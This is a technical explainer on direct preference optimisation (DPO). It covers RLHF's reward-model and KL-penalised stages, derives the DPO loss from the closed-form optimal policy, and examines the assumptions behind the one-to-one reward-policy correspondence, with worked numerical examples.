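# Direct preference optimisation and the correspondence between reward functions and optimal policies

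## Preference data, reward models and the KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the first widely used chat assistants. In RLHF, developers first fit a separate model that scores responses roughly as people would, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function and needs no separate scoring model.

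DPO can do this because of a mathematical link between reward functions and the language models that are optimal for them. Most of DPO's interesting properties, including many of its failures, depend on the conditions under which this link holds. The link is a property of two-stage RLHF, so this section first describes the two stages.

### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To answer a prompt x, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T, is therefore a product:

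π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) calls a model seen this way a "probabilistic policy". The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF the action is usually the entire response, so each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score.

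Products like this shrink quickly. If each token of a 200-token response has probability one half, the whole response has probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Its natural logarithm is about −139, which is easy to represent. Logarithms also turn the product into a sum over tokens and the ratio of two probabilities into a difference. For these reasons, log π(y|x) appears in nearly every formula that follows.

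A language model pretrained on web text is a policy for continuing documents, so it may not answer a question it is given. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with a question about Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on good responses that people have written to a set of prompts, adjusting its parameters to make −log π(y|x) small on those responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions.

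The best-known version of the recipe is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Further training starts from the resulting SFT model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which is used in later stages to measure how far the model has moved.

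### Why comparisons

Demonstrations require someone to write good answers. Lambert gives the usual intuition that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. For example, a reader who could never write a decent sonnet can often say which of two is worse. Each comparison also includes an example of what to avoid, which demonstrations lack.

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked preferred (or chosen) and the other dispreferred (or rejected). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, mostly sampled from the SFT model. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reward-model dataset covered 33,000 training prompts.

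Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people for numerical scores instead of comparisons, and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. In their experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Many later projects collect a strength of preference ("much better", "slightly better") but commonly discard it and record only which option was preferred.

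Comparisons are still noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. On a harder task, picking the best of four texts, Ziegler and his co-authors agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and agreed less often with their hired labellers. The label also records only which response in a pair was preferred, and both may be wrong.

Lambert reports that, since those papers, strong models have come to write better demonstrations than most people can supply at scale, so the original argument about the cost of ideal answers is now weaker. It is less clear whether AI can replace people in labelling preferences, though the mathematics is the same either way. Academic work finds that labels from AI judges do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset, and a contract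 of around $500,000 counts as a small one.

### The first stage: from comparisons to a reward

The first stage of RLHF turns a pile of pairs into a reward function r(x, y), which gives a number to any response to any prompt. Since people disagree, the reward has to predict probabilities of preference and not fixed verdicts. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking items from paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ to be

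p(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r(x, y) gives a shorter form,

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and σ is the logistic function. Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and the other a reward of 2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins 73% of comparisons. With no gap the prediction is 50%, with a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Put differently, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

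(The 73% here has nothing to do with the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. Two people who each favour the better response with probability 0.73, independently, agree only about 61% of the time. If all pairs had the same gap, 73% agreement would correspond to a gap of roughly 1.6.)

Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore can't show whether two responses to a prompt were both excellent or both terrible, and they determine the reward only up to an added amount that depends on the prompt. Reward functions that differ by such an amount are equivalent. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall level by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The equivalence is a minor detail in two-stage RLHF, but the derivation of DPO depends on it.

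The reward model itself is usually another language model. Developers take the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. They then choose its parameters to make the observed preferences as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one, the loss on one pair is

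loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and training minimises its average over the dataset. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the loss is 0.69. A gap of 1 in the right direction brings it down to 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 1.31. This is ordinary binary classification, with the pair as the input and the labeller's choice as the label.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict human preferences by splitting their labellers into five groups and repeatedly training models on four of them. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the left-out group. That is about as well as one labeller predicts another, but it is still far from perfect, and the errors carry over into the second stage. A separate question is whether Bradley-Terry describes human preferences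 at all.

### The second stage: reward minus a penalty

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest reward it can. This goes badly. The reward model has seen only responses of the kind the SFT model writes, and a policy free to go anywhere will find strange text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherent continuations from a sentiment reward pursued without any constraint. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference:

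maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from the policy π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, so it measures how much more probable the trained policy's typical responses are under that policy than under the reference, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

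The KL penalty is asymmetric because it averages over the trained policy's own responses. It is large when the policy produces responses that the reference would almost never produce, and much smaller when the policy stops producing responses that the reference produces.

The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

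| Probability of A and B | Expected reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At β = 1, always choosing A is worse than not training, despite its perfect reward. At β = 0.1, it is the best of the three. A smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference to gain reward.

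Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid, and it preserves some variety in the responses. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, because they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic. The first reason matters most in later work, because the reward is an estimate and the penalty limits how far anyone has to trust it.

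### Why this takes reinforcement learning

Gradient descent can fit the reward model directly, because the preference pairs are a fixed dataset and the loss is a smooth function of the parameters. In the second stage, the objective is an average over responses that the policy generates itself, and these change as the policy changes. Sampling a token is also a discrete step, so the reward can't be differentiated through the sampled text with respect to the policy's parameters.

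Reinforcement learning handles this by trial and error. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes tokens more probable where the result was better than expected and less probable where it was worse. It also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, so that a single batch cannot ruin the policy.

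"Expectations" here come from another network, the value function or critic, which predicts from a partial response how much reward will follow. PPO therefore normally keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. It trains only the policy and the critic. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts PPO's memory use at more than three times that of SFT. Counting only the memory tied to parameters, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that PPO needs about 280 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with about 140 GB for a method that needs only the policy and the reference policy. A single high-end GPU of the period held 80 GB. Even with eight newer H100 GPUs, the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO runs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024)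 had to keep the reference policy and the reward model in ordinary computer memory.

PPO is also slow, partly because every step begins by generating new responses token by token. In one setup that Santacroce and colleagues measured, which trained only a small set of added parameters, inference took 17.2 of the 18.8 seconds spent per sample. Full training adds the time needed to update the critic. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that for a model with 4 billion parameters, this update took 151 seconds per step, compared with 160 seconds for the policy update, and a run of 300 steps took 388 GPU-hours.

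The difficulty of tuning is harder to measure, but practitioners complain about it at least as much. Santacroce and colleagues describe PPO's results as highly inconsistent. On question-and-answer data from StackExchange, they found that models learned to repeat their answers, which they attributed to flaws in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model of that size could be unstable. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target distance.

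People put up with all this because it worked. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Still, it is odd that the second stage takes so much work. Once the first stage is over, the reward function, the reference policy and β are all fixed, and no new human judgement enters. The second stage is then a well-defined maximisation problem. Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the form of its solution in 2019, but used it only to check how close PPO came to the optimum in a test where they knew the true reward. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the second stage could be solved analytically, so that only the first remained.

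## How the DPO loss is derived

The second stage of RLHF has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every response under the best possible policy. Nobody can evaluate this formula for a language model, because it contains a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy, then put that expression into the Bradley-Terry model, where the sum cancels. The resulting loss on preference pairs involves only the policy and the reference policy.

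### Solving the second stage

For a single prompt x, the second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so they fit under one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Taking prompts one at a time is valid only if the policy's answers to one prompt don't limit its answers to another. The derivation assumes this by letting π be any assignment of probabilities to responses, whether or not a neural network could represent it.

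Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, of

E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm:

E[log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)) )]

This would be the KL divergence of π from the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values for the different responses don't generally add up to one. The remedy is to divide by their sum, the partition function:

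Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This gives a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The old denominator equals Z(x) π*(y|x), so the quantity to minimise is

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward, the reference policy and β, but not on π, so only the first term, KL(π ‖ π*), changes with π. By Gibbs' inequality, this term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at π* and π* is the optimal policy. The inequality follows from log t ≤ t − 1, which holds for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging over π shows that −KL(π ‖ π*) is at most 1 − 1 = 0.

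Multiplying by −β again recovers the original objective in a form that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derived for a general choice among actions:

objective = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The maximum value of the objective is β log Z(x), which π* attains. Every other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. In the previous section's two-response example, with β = 1, π* gives response A a probability of 73% and scores 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the best policy in that section's table.

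*Learning When to Think* (2026) reaches the same answer with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero and using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one response to another with a higher reward after the penalty would raise the objective.

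The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. An extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. On their account, the formula defines a target, and getting a model to produce text with those probabilities is a separate problem. PPO is one approximate way to do it.

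### Solving for the reward

The formula turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. The first term alone is therefore a reward function equivalent to r. It is the implicit reward of the policy π*. (Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of this form, under conditions that the next section sets out.)

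### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, the products π_ref exp(r/β) are 0.5e ≈ 1.359, 0.3e² ≈ 2.217 and 0.2. Their sum, Z, is about 3.776, and dividing each product by Z gives the optimal probabilities. At β = 0.5, the exponents double, the products become about 3.695, 16.379 and 0.2, and Z rises to about 20.274.

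| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Implicit reward at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Implicit reward at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.360 | −0.33 | 0.182 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.587 | 0.67 | 0.808 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.053 | −1.33 | 0.010 | −1.50 |

The implicit rewards are computed from the probabilities alone. For B at β = 1, for example, the implicit reward is log(0.587/0.3) ≈ 0.67. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z, which is 1.33 at β = 1 and 1.50 at β = 0.5. Because this constant is the same for A, B and C, the differences between their rewards are correct at both values of β, with B 1 above A and A 1 above C.

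Response A has a positive reward, but its log ratio is negative, so the optimal policy makes it less likely than the reference policy does. The sign of the reward doesn't determine this, because adding the same constant to all three rewards would leave the optimal policy unchanged. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average of the rewards under the reference policy that gives more weight to high rewards. This is never below the ordinary average, which is 1.1 here, so A, with a reward of 1, loses probability at every value of β.

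### Substituting into the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses exponentials of rewards. If ρ(y) is short for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the expression for the reward gives exp r(x, y) = Z(x)^β ρ(y)^β. The probability that a labeller prefers y to y′ is then

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = Z(x)^β ρ(y)^β / [Z(x)^β ρ(y)^β + Z(x)^β ρ(y′)^β]

Every term contains the factor Z(x)^β, so it cancels. Dividing top and bottom by ρ(y)^β and writing the result with the logistic function σ leaves

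p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) )

In the example at β = 1, the ratios for B and A are 1.957 and 0.720. The predicted probability that B wins is 1.957/(1.957 + 0.720) ≈ 0.73, which matches σ(2 − 1), the probability under the true rewards. At β = 0.5, the ratios are different but the prediction is still 0.73.

The method would be impractical if Z(x) did not cancel, because computing Z(x) requires a separate sum over all possible responses for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

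Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy. One could in principle estimate it from a sample, but a few rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose that one response in 10,000 has a reward of 2, the rest have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Then Z(x) is about 48,500, nearly all of it from the rare response. About nine times in ten, a sample of 1,000 responses would miss that response and give an estimate of 1. Rafailov and colleagues say the closed form was hard to use in practice because estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

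The β log Z(x) terms cancel because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. If labellers instead scored each response out of ten, a loss that fitted those scores would still contain β log Z(x). If they compared answers to two different prompts, the difference between the prompts' β log Z terms would remain.

### The loss

The equation above holds for the optimal policy π*, which nobody has. But if labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some unknown reward, their choices are also a sample from the probabilities on the left-hand side. So one can put a trainable policy π_θ, with parameters θ, in the place of π* and adjust θ until the observed choices are as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response y_w and dispreferred response y_l, this gives the DPO loss:

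loss = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the policy's implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. DPO still fits a reward model to the comparisons, but Rafailov and colleagues chose the form of that model so that its optimal policy is π_θ itself. Fitting the reward model therefore also trains the policy, so DPO doesn't need the second stage, reinforcement learning.

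At the start of training π_θ usually equals π_ref, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose many labellers compare A and B from the example, and 73% prefer B. The average loss on those comparisons falls to 0.58 when B's implicit reward is 1 above A's, then rises as the gap widens, reaching 0.86 at a gap of 3. With enough labels per pair, the loss is therefore lowest at the true reward gap. Real datasets often have just one label per pair, in which case the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the preferred response.

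### Rankings of more than two responses

Labellers sometimes rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a ranking from y₁ (best) to y_K (worst),

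p(y₁ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_k exp r(x, y_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp r(x, y_j)

where k runs from 1 to K. With the rewards of the example, the ranking B, A, C has a probability of about 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49: B is the first choice among three with probability 0.67, and A then beats C with probability 0.73.

Substituting the policy for the reward, as before, puts a factor Z(x)^β in the numerator of each fraction and in every term of its denominator, so the partition function cancels. The DPO loss for a ranking is the negative logarithm of the product of these fractions, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of r. For K = 2 it is the pairwise loss. Lambert reports that practitioners use the ranking version far less than the pairwise one.

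### The algorithm in practice

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the reference policy, have people label which one they prefer, and then minimise the loss. The researchers note that most users would rather use an existing public preference dataset. If the SFT model that produced the dataset's responses is available, it serves as the reference policy. Otherwise, the researchers first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses alone and use that, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the unknown source of the data.

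The loss on one pair needs four numbers, each a sum of token log-probabilities over a whole response:

1. log π_θ(y_w|x), from the policy in training
2. log π_θ(y_l|x), from the same policy
3. log π_ref(y_w|x), from the frozen reference policy
4. log π_ref(y_l|x), from the frozen reference policy

For each of the two responses, preferred and rejected, the program subtracts the log-probability under the reference model from the log-probability under the policy. It then subtracts the rejected response's result from the preferred response's, multiplies the difference by β, and applies −log σ.

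For example, suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −122 and the dispreferred one −130, and after some training the policy gives them −120 and −135. The policy's gap is 15 and the reference policy's is 8. Multiplying the difference of 7 by β = 0.1 gives 0.7, and the loss is 0.40. The preferred response is now about 7 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the dispreferred one about 1/150 as probable. Even so, the model predicts only a 67% chance that a labeller would choose the preferred response, because at a small β an ordinary difference in reward corresponds to very large changes in probability.

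Only the first two numbers change during training. The reference policy is frozen, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then remove the policy from memory. Lambert says this cuts peak memory use by about half. DPO generates no text during training and needs no reward model or critic. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default (0.5 for summarisation), batches of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

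### What was new in 2023

The closed form for the optimal policy is much older than DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work for it. In one of the papers they cite, *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), Peters and Schaal taught simulated robot arms by trying motor commands, weighting each by an exponential function of its reward, and fitting the next policy to the weighted commands. The closed form also reweights a policy by exponentiated reward, but Peters and Schaal's method has no explicit KL penalty.

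*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) starts from a limit on the KL divergence and derives the same formula, with the advantage of an action (how much better it turned out than expected) in place of the reward. The method then trains a network to imitate past actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/β). It has to cap these weights because they can grow very large.

Control as inference, a parallel line of work, derives exponentiated rewards from probability theory. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) introduces a binary variable for whether an action is optimal, sets the probability that it is optimal to the exponential of the reward, and asks which actions are likely given optimality. Levine traces versions of the idea to work by several authors between 2008 and 2012. Korbak and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning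 language models a year before DPO.

The step from the policy back to the reward also had a precedent. Schulman and colleagues wrote the value of an action as a constant plus β times the log ratio, as above, to show that two families of reinforcement learning algorithms are equivalent. But they fitted this expression to observed rewards with a squared error, so the constant, which corresponds to β log Z(x), stayed in the loss and the algorithm had to learn it too.

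The new step in 2023 was to substitute the expression into a preference model, where the constant cancels. According to the paper, Sharma had started a discussion about replacing PPO with weighted regression, and Rafailov derived the DPO objective.

SLiC-HF, another method for training on preferences without reinforcement learning, came out slightly before DPO, according to Lambert. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes its loss as pushing the log-probability of the preferred response above that of the dispreferred one by a fixed margin, with an added supervised term on good responses. The loss contains no reference policy. DPO's loss measures each response against the reference policy because it is derived from the KL-regularised objective. This derivation also ties DPO's solution to the policy that two-stage RLHF is meant to find.

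## What the one-to-one correspondence assumes

DPO fits a reward to preference data, but only a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO loses nothing through this restriction, because every reward function is equivalent to exactly one reward of this form. If some reward functions had no such equivalent, an ordinary reward model might fit preferences that DPO could not. The proof takes a few lines, but it depends on several conditions and is easy to overinterpret.

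### Equivalent rewards

Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt, and each class contains all the reward functions equivalent to one another. In the previous section's example with responses A, B and C, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (101, 102, 100) belong to the same class. The rewards (2, 4, 0) belong to a different class because the gaps between responses are twice as large.

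Lemma 1 of the DPO paper is that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences under both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, because f(x) cancels just as β log Z(x) does.

Lemma 2 is that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Rafailov and colleagues prove it by putting r + f into the closed form for π*, where exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. A shorter argument is that adding f(x) to the reward raises every policy's expected reward on that prompt by f(x), because each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the ranking of policies and the best policy stay the same. This argument doesn't depend on the form of the penalty, so it works for other penalties too.

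The correspondence also requires the converses of both lemmas. If two rewards give the same preference probability for every pair of responses, the difference in reward between the two responses must be the same under both, because the logistic function is strictly increasing, so the rewards are equivalent. If two rewards have the same optimal policy π* at the same β, each equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so they are also equivalent.

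*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether data about a reward are good enough for a given use. The data suffice if the changes to the reward that they cannot reveal do not affect the result. DPO works because its preference data pass this test. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt. Adding such constants, which can differ between prompts, is exactly the kind of change that leaves the KL-regularised optimal policy the same.

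Counting the free numbers in a reward and in a policy gives the same answer. The count carries over directly from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), which studies how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. For a prompt with k possible responses, a reward consists of k numbers, but a policy has only k − 1 free numbers because its probabilities sum to one. The policy can therefore determine everything about the reward except one number per prompt.

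### One reward of the right form in each class

Theorem 1 assumes that π_ref(y|x) > 0 for every prompt and response and that β > 0. Under these assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The derivation of DPO already contains the proof. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives the implicit reward of that reward's optimal policy, which has the required form. The new reward is still in the class because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt.

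Proposition 1 adds that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose it contained two, built from policies π and π′. Since they are equivalent,

β log(π′(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + f(x)

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β)

Summing both sides over all responses gives exp(f(x)/β) = 1, because the probabilities on each side add up to one. Therefore f(x) = 0, so the two rewards are the same, and so are the two policies.

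DPO selects from each class the reward whose partition function equals 1. Putting β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for Z(x) gives the sum of π_ref × (π/π_ref), which simplifies to the sum of π, which is 1. In the example at β = 1, the selected reward is (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33), which averages −0.23 under the reference policy and 0.21 under the optimal policy. In general, the average under the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, and the average under π is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative.

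This choice of level doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does affect reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues point out that PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy if the reward is used without subtracting β log Z(x). A critic can learn this term, but that is hard to do well. Earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which amounts to estimating the term from a single sample.

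### When the conditions fail

The theorem establishes a one-to-one correspondence between classes of finite rewards and policies that give every response a positive probability. Besides the two conditions in its statement, it relies on three more from the derivation: Z(x) is finite, the policy can be any distribution, and the penalty is the KL divergence.

Suppose first that the reference policy gives some response zero probability. Any policy that produced this response would have an infinite KL penalty, so the optimal policy never produces it, however high its reward. If C had zero reference probability in the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would have the same optimal policy, although labellers would make opposite choices about C. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, note that one can still solve the problem over the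 responses that the reference can produce, but with no guarantee for the others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a related result for decisions made over several steps, where rewards on events that have zero probability under optimal behaviour cannot be inferred from that behaviour.

The reference model must give every response a positive probability. This normally holds because a language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive. It can fail if the sampling program discards unlikely tokens and the developer treats the truncated distribution as the reference. A response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ satisfies this condition, but a dataset sampled from the reference will almost certainly not contain it. Latham and Moharrami also distinguish a reference that covers every response from data that contain enough information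 about each one.

The correspondence requires β > 0 because the optimal policy depends on the sizes of the reward gaps only when there is a penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the example picks B about 99.992% of the time and A about 0.008% of the time. These probabilities still determine the reward gap between A and B exactly, although estimating it by sampling would take a great many responses. At β = 0, the optimal policy picks B every time, whether the rewards are (1, 2, 0) or (1.9, 2, −500), so the gap can't be recovered from the policy.

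Cao and colleagues trace this problem to Kalman's 1964 work on control. If an agent simply maximises its reward, its behaviour shows which actions are best and almost nothing else, and a constant reward would explain any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues work out exactly how much different kinds of policy reveal about the reward. A plain optimal policy is consistent with every reward that makes the same actions optimal, whereas a policy that spreads its probability according to exponentiated values narrows the reward down much further. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also concludes that narrowing the reward down this far depends on entropy regularisation, a family of penalties that includes KL.

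Z(x) can be infinite only if there are infinitely many possible responses. For example, suppose the reference policy stops after each token with probability one half, so that a response has n tokens with probability (1/2)ⁿ, and the reward is one point per token. A policy that always writes n tokens, and otherwise follows the reference, earns n points and has a KL divergence of about 0.69n from the reference. At β = 1, its objective is about 0.31n, which grows without limit as n increases, so no policy is optimal. If β exceeds about 1.44, Z(x) is finite and an optimal policy exists. Developers normally cap the length of responses, which makes the number of possible responses, and therefore Z(x), finite.

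The derivation also assumes that π can be any distribution, but no neural network can represent every distribution over 10⁹⁴⁰ responses. With a smaller policy class, Proposition 1 still holds, because its proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one, but Theorem 1 no longer does. If the optimal policy for some reward lies outside the policy class, DPO cannot represent that reward, and the policy it finds may differ from the one that reinforcement learning would find.

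### Penalties other than KL

The KL penalty is the easiest of these conditions to relax. It belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(u), where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used so far, which is often called the reverse KL. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, worked out which members of the family allow a loss like DPO's.

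At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. For all responses with positive probability, r(x, y) − β f′(u) must therefore have the same value, λ(x), where f′ is the derivative of f. This gives

r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x)

The prompt term λ(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, just as β log Z(x) does. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with f′ in place of the logarithm. For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and λ(x) absorbs the extra 1.

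If the optimal policy gives a response zero probability, the response's reward can be anything up to β f′(0) + λ(x), because lowering it further would not change the policy. The gap below this bound can differ between responses, so it doesn't cancel. The formula is therefore reliable only if the optimal policy never assigns zero probability.

Wang and colleagues guarantee that the optimal policy gives every response positive probability by requiring that π_ref is positive everywhere, that f′ is invertible, and that zero lies outside the domain of f′. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses a condition that is easier to check, which is that f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u goes to zero. Giving a little probability to a response that had none then reduces the penalty at an unlimited rate, which outweighs any finite difference in reward.

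| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | f′ near u = 0 | Does the formula always hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | Yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | Yes |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | −2 | No |
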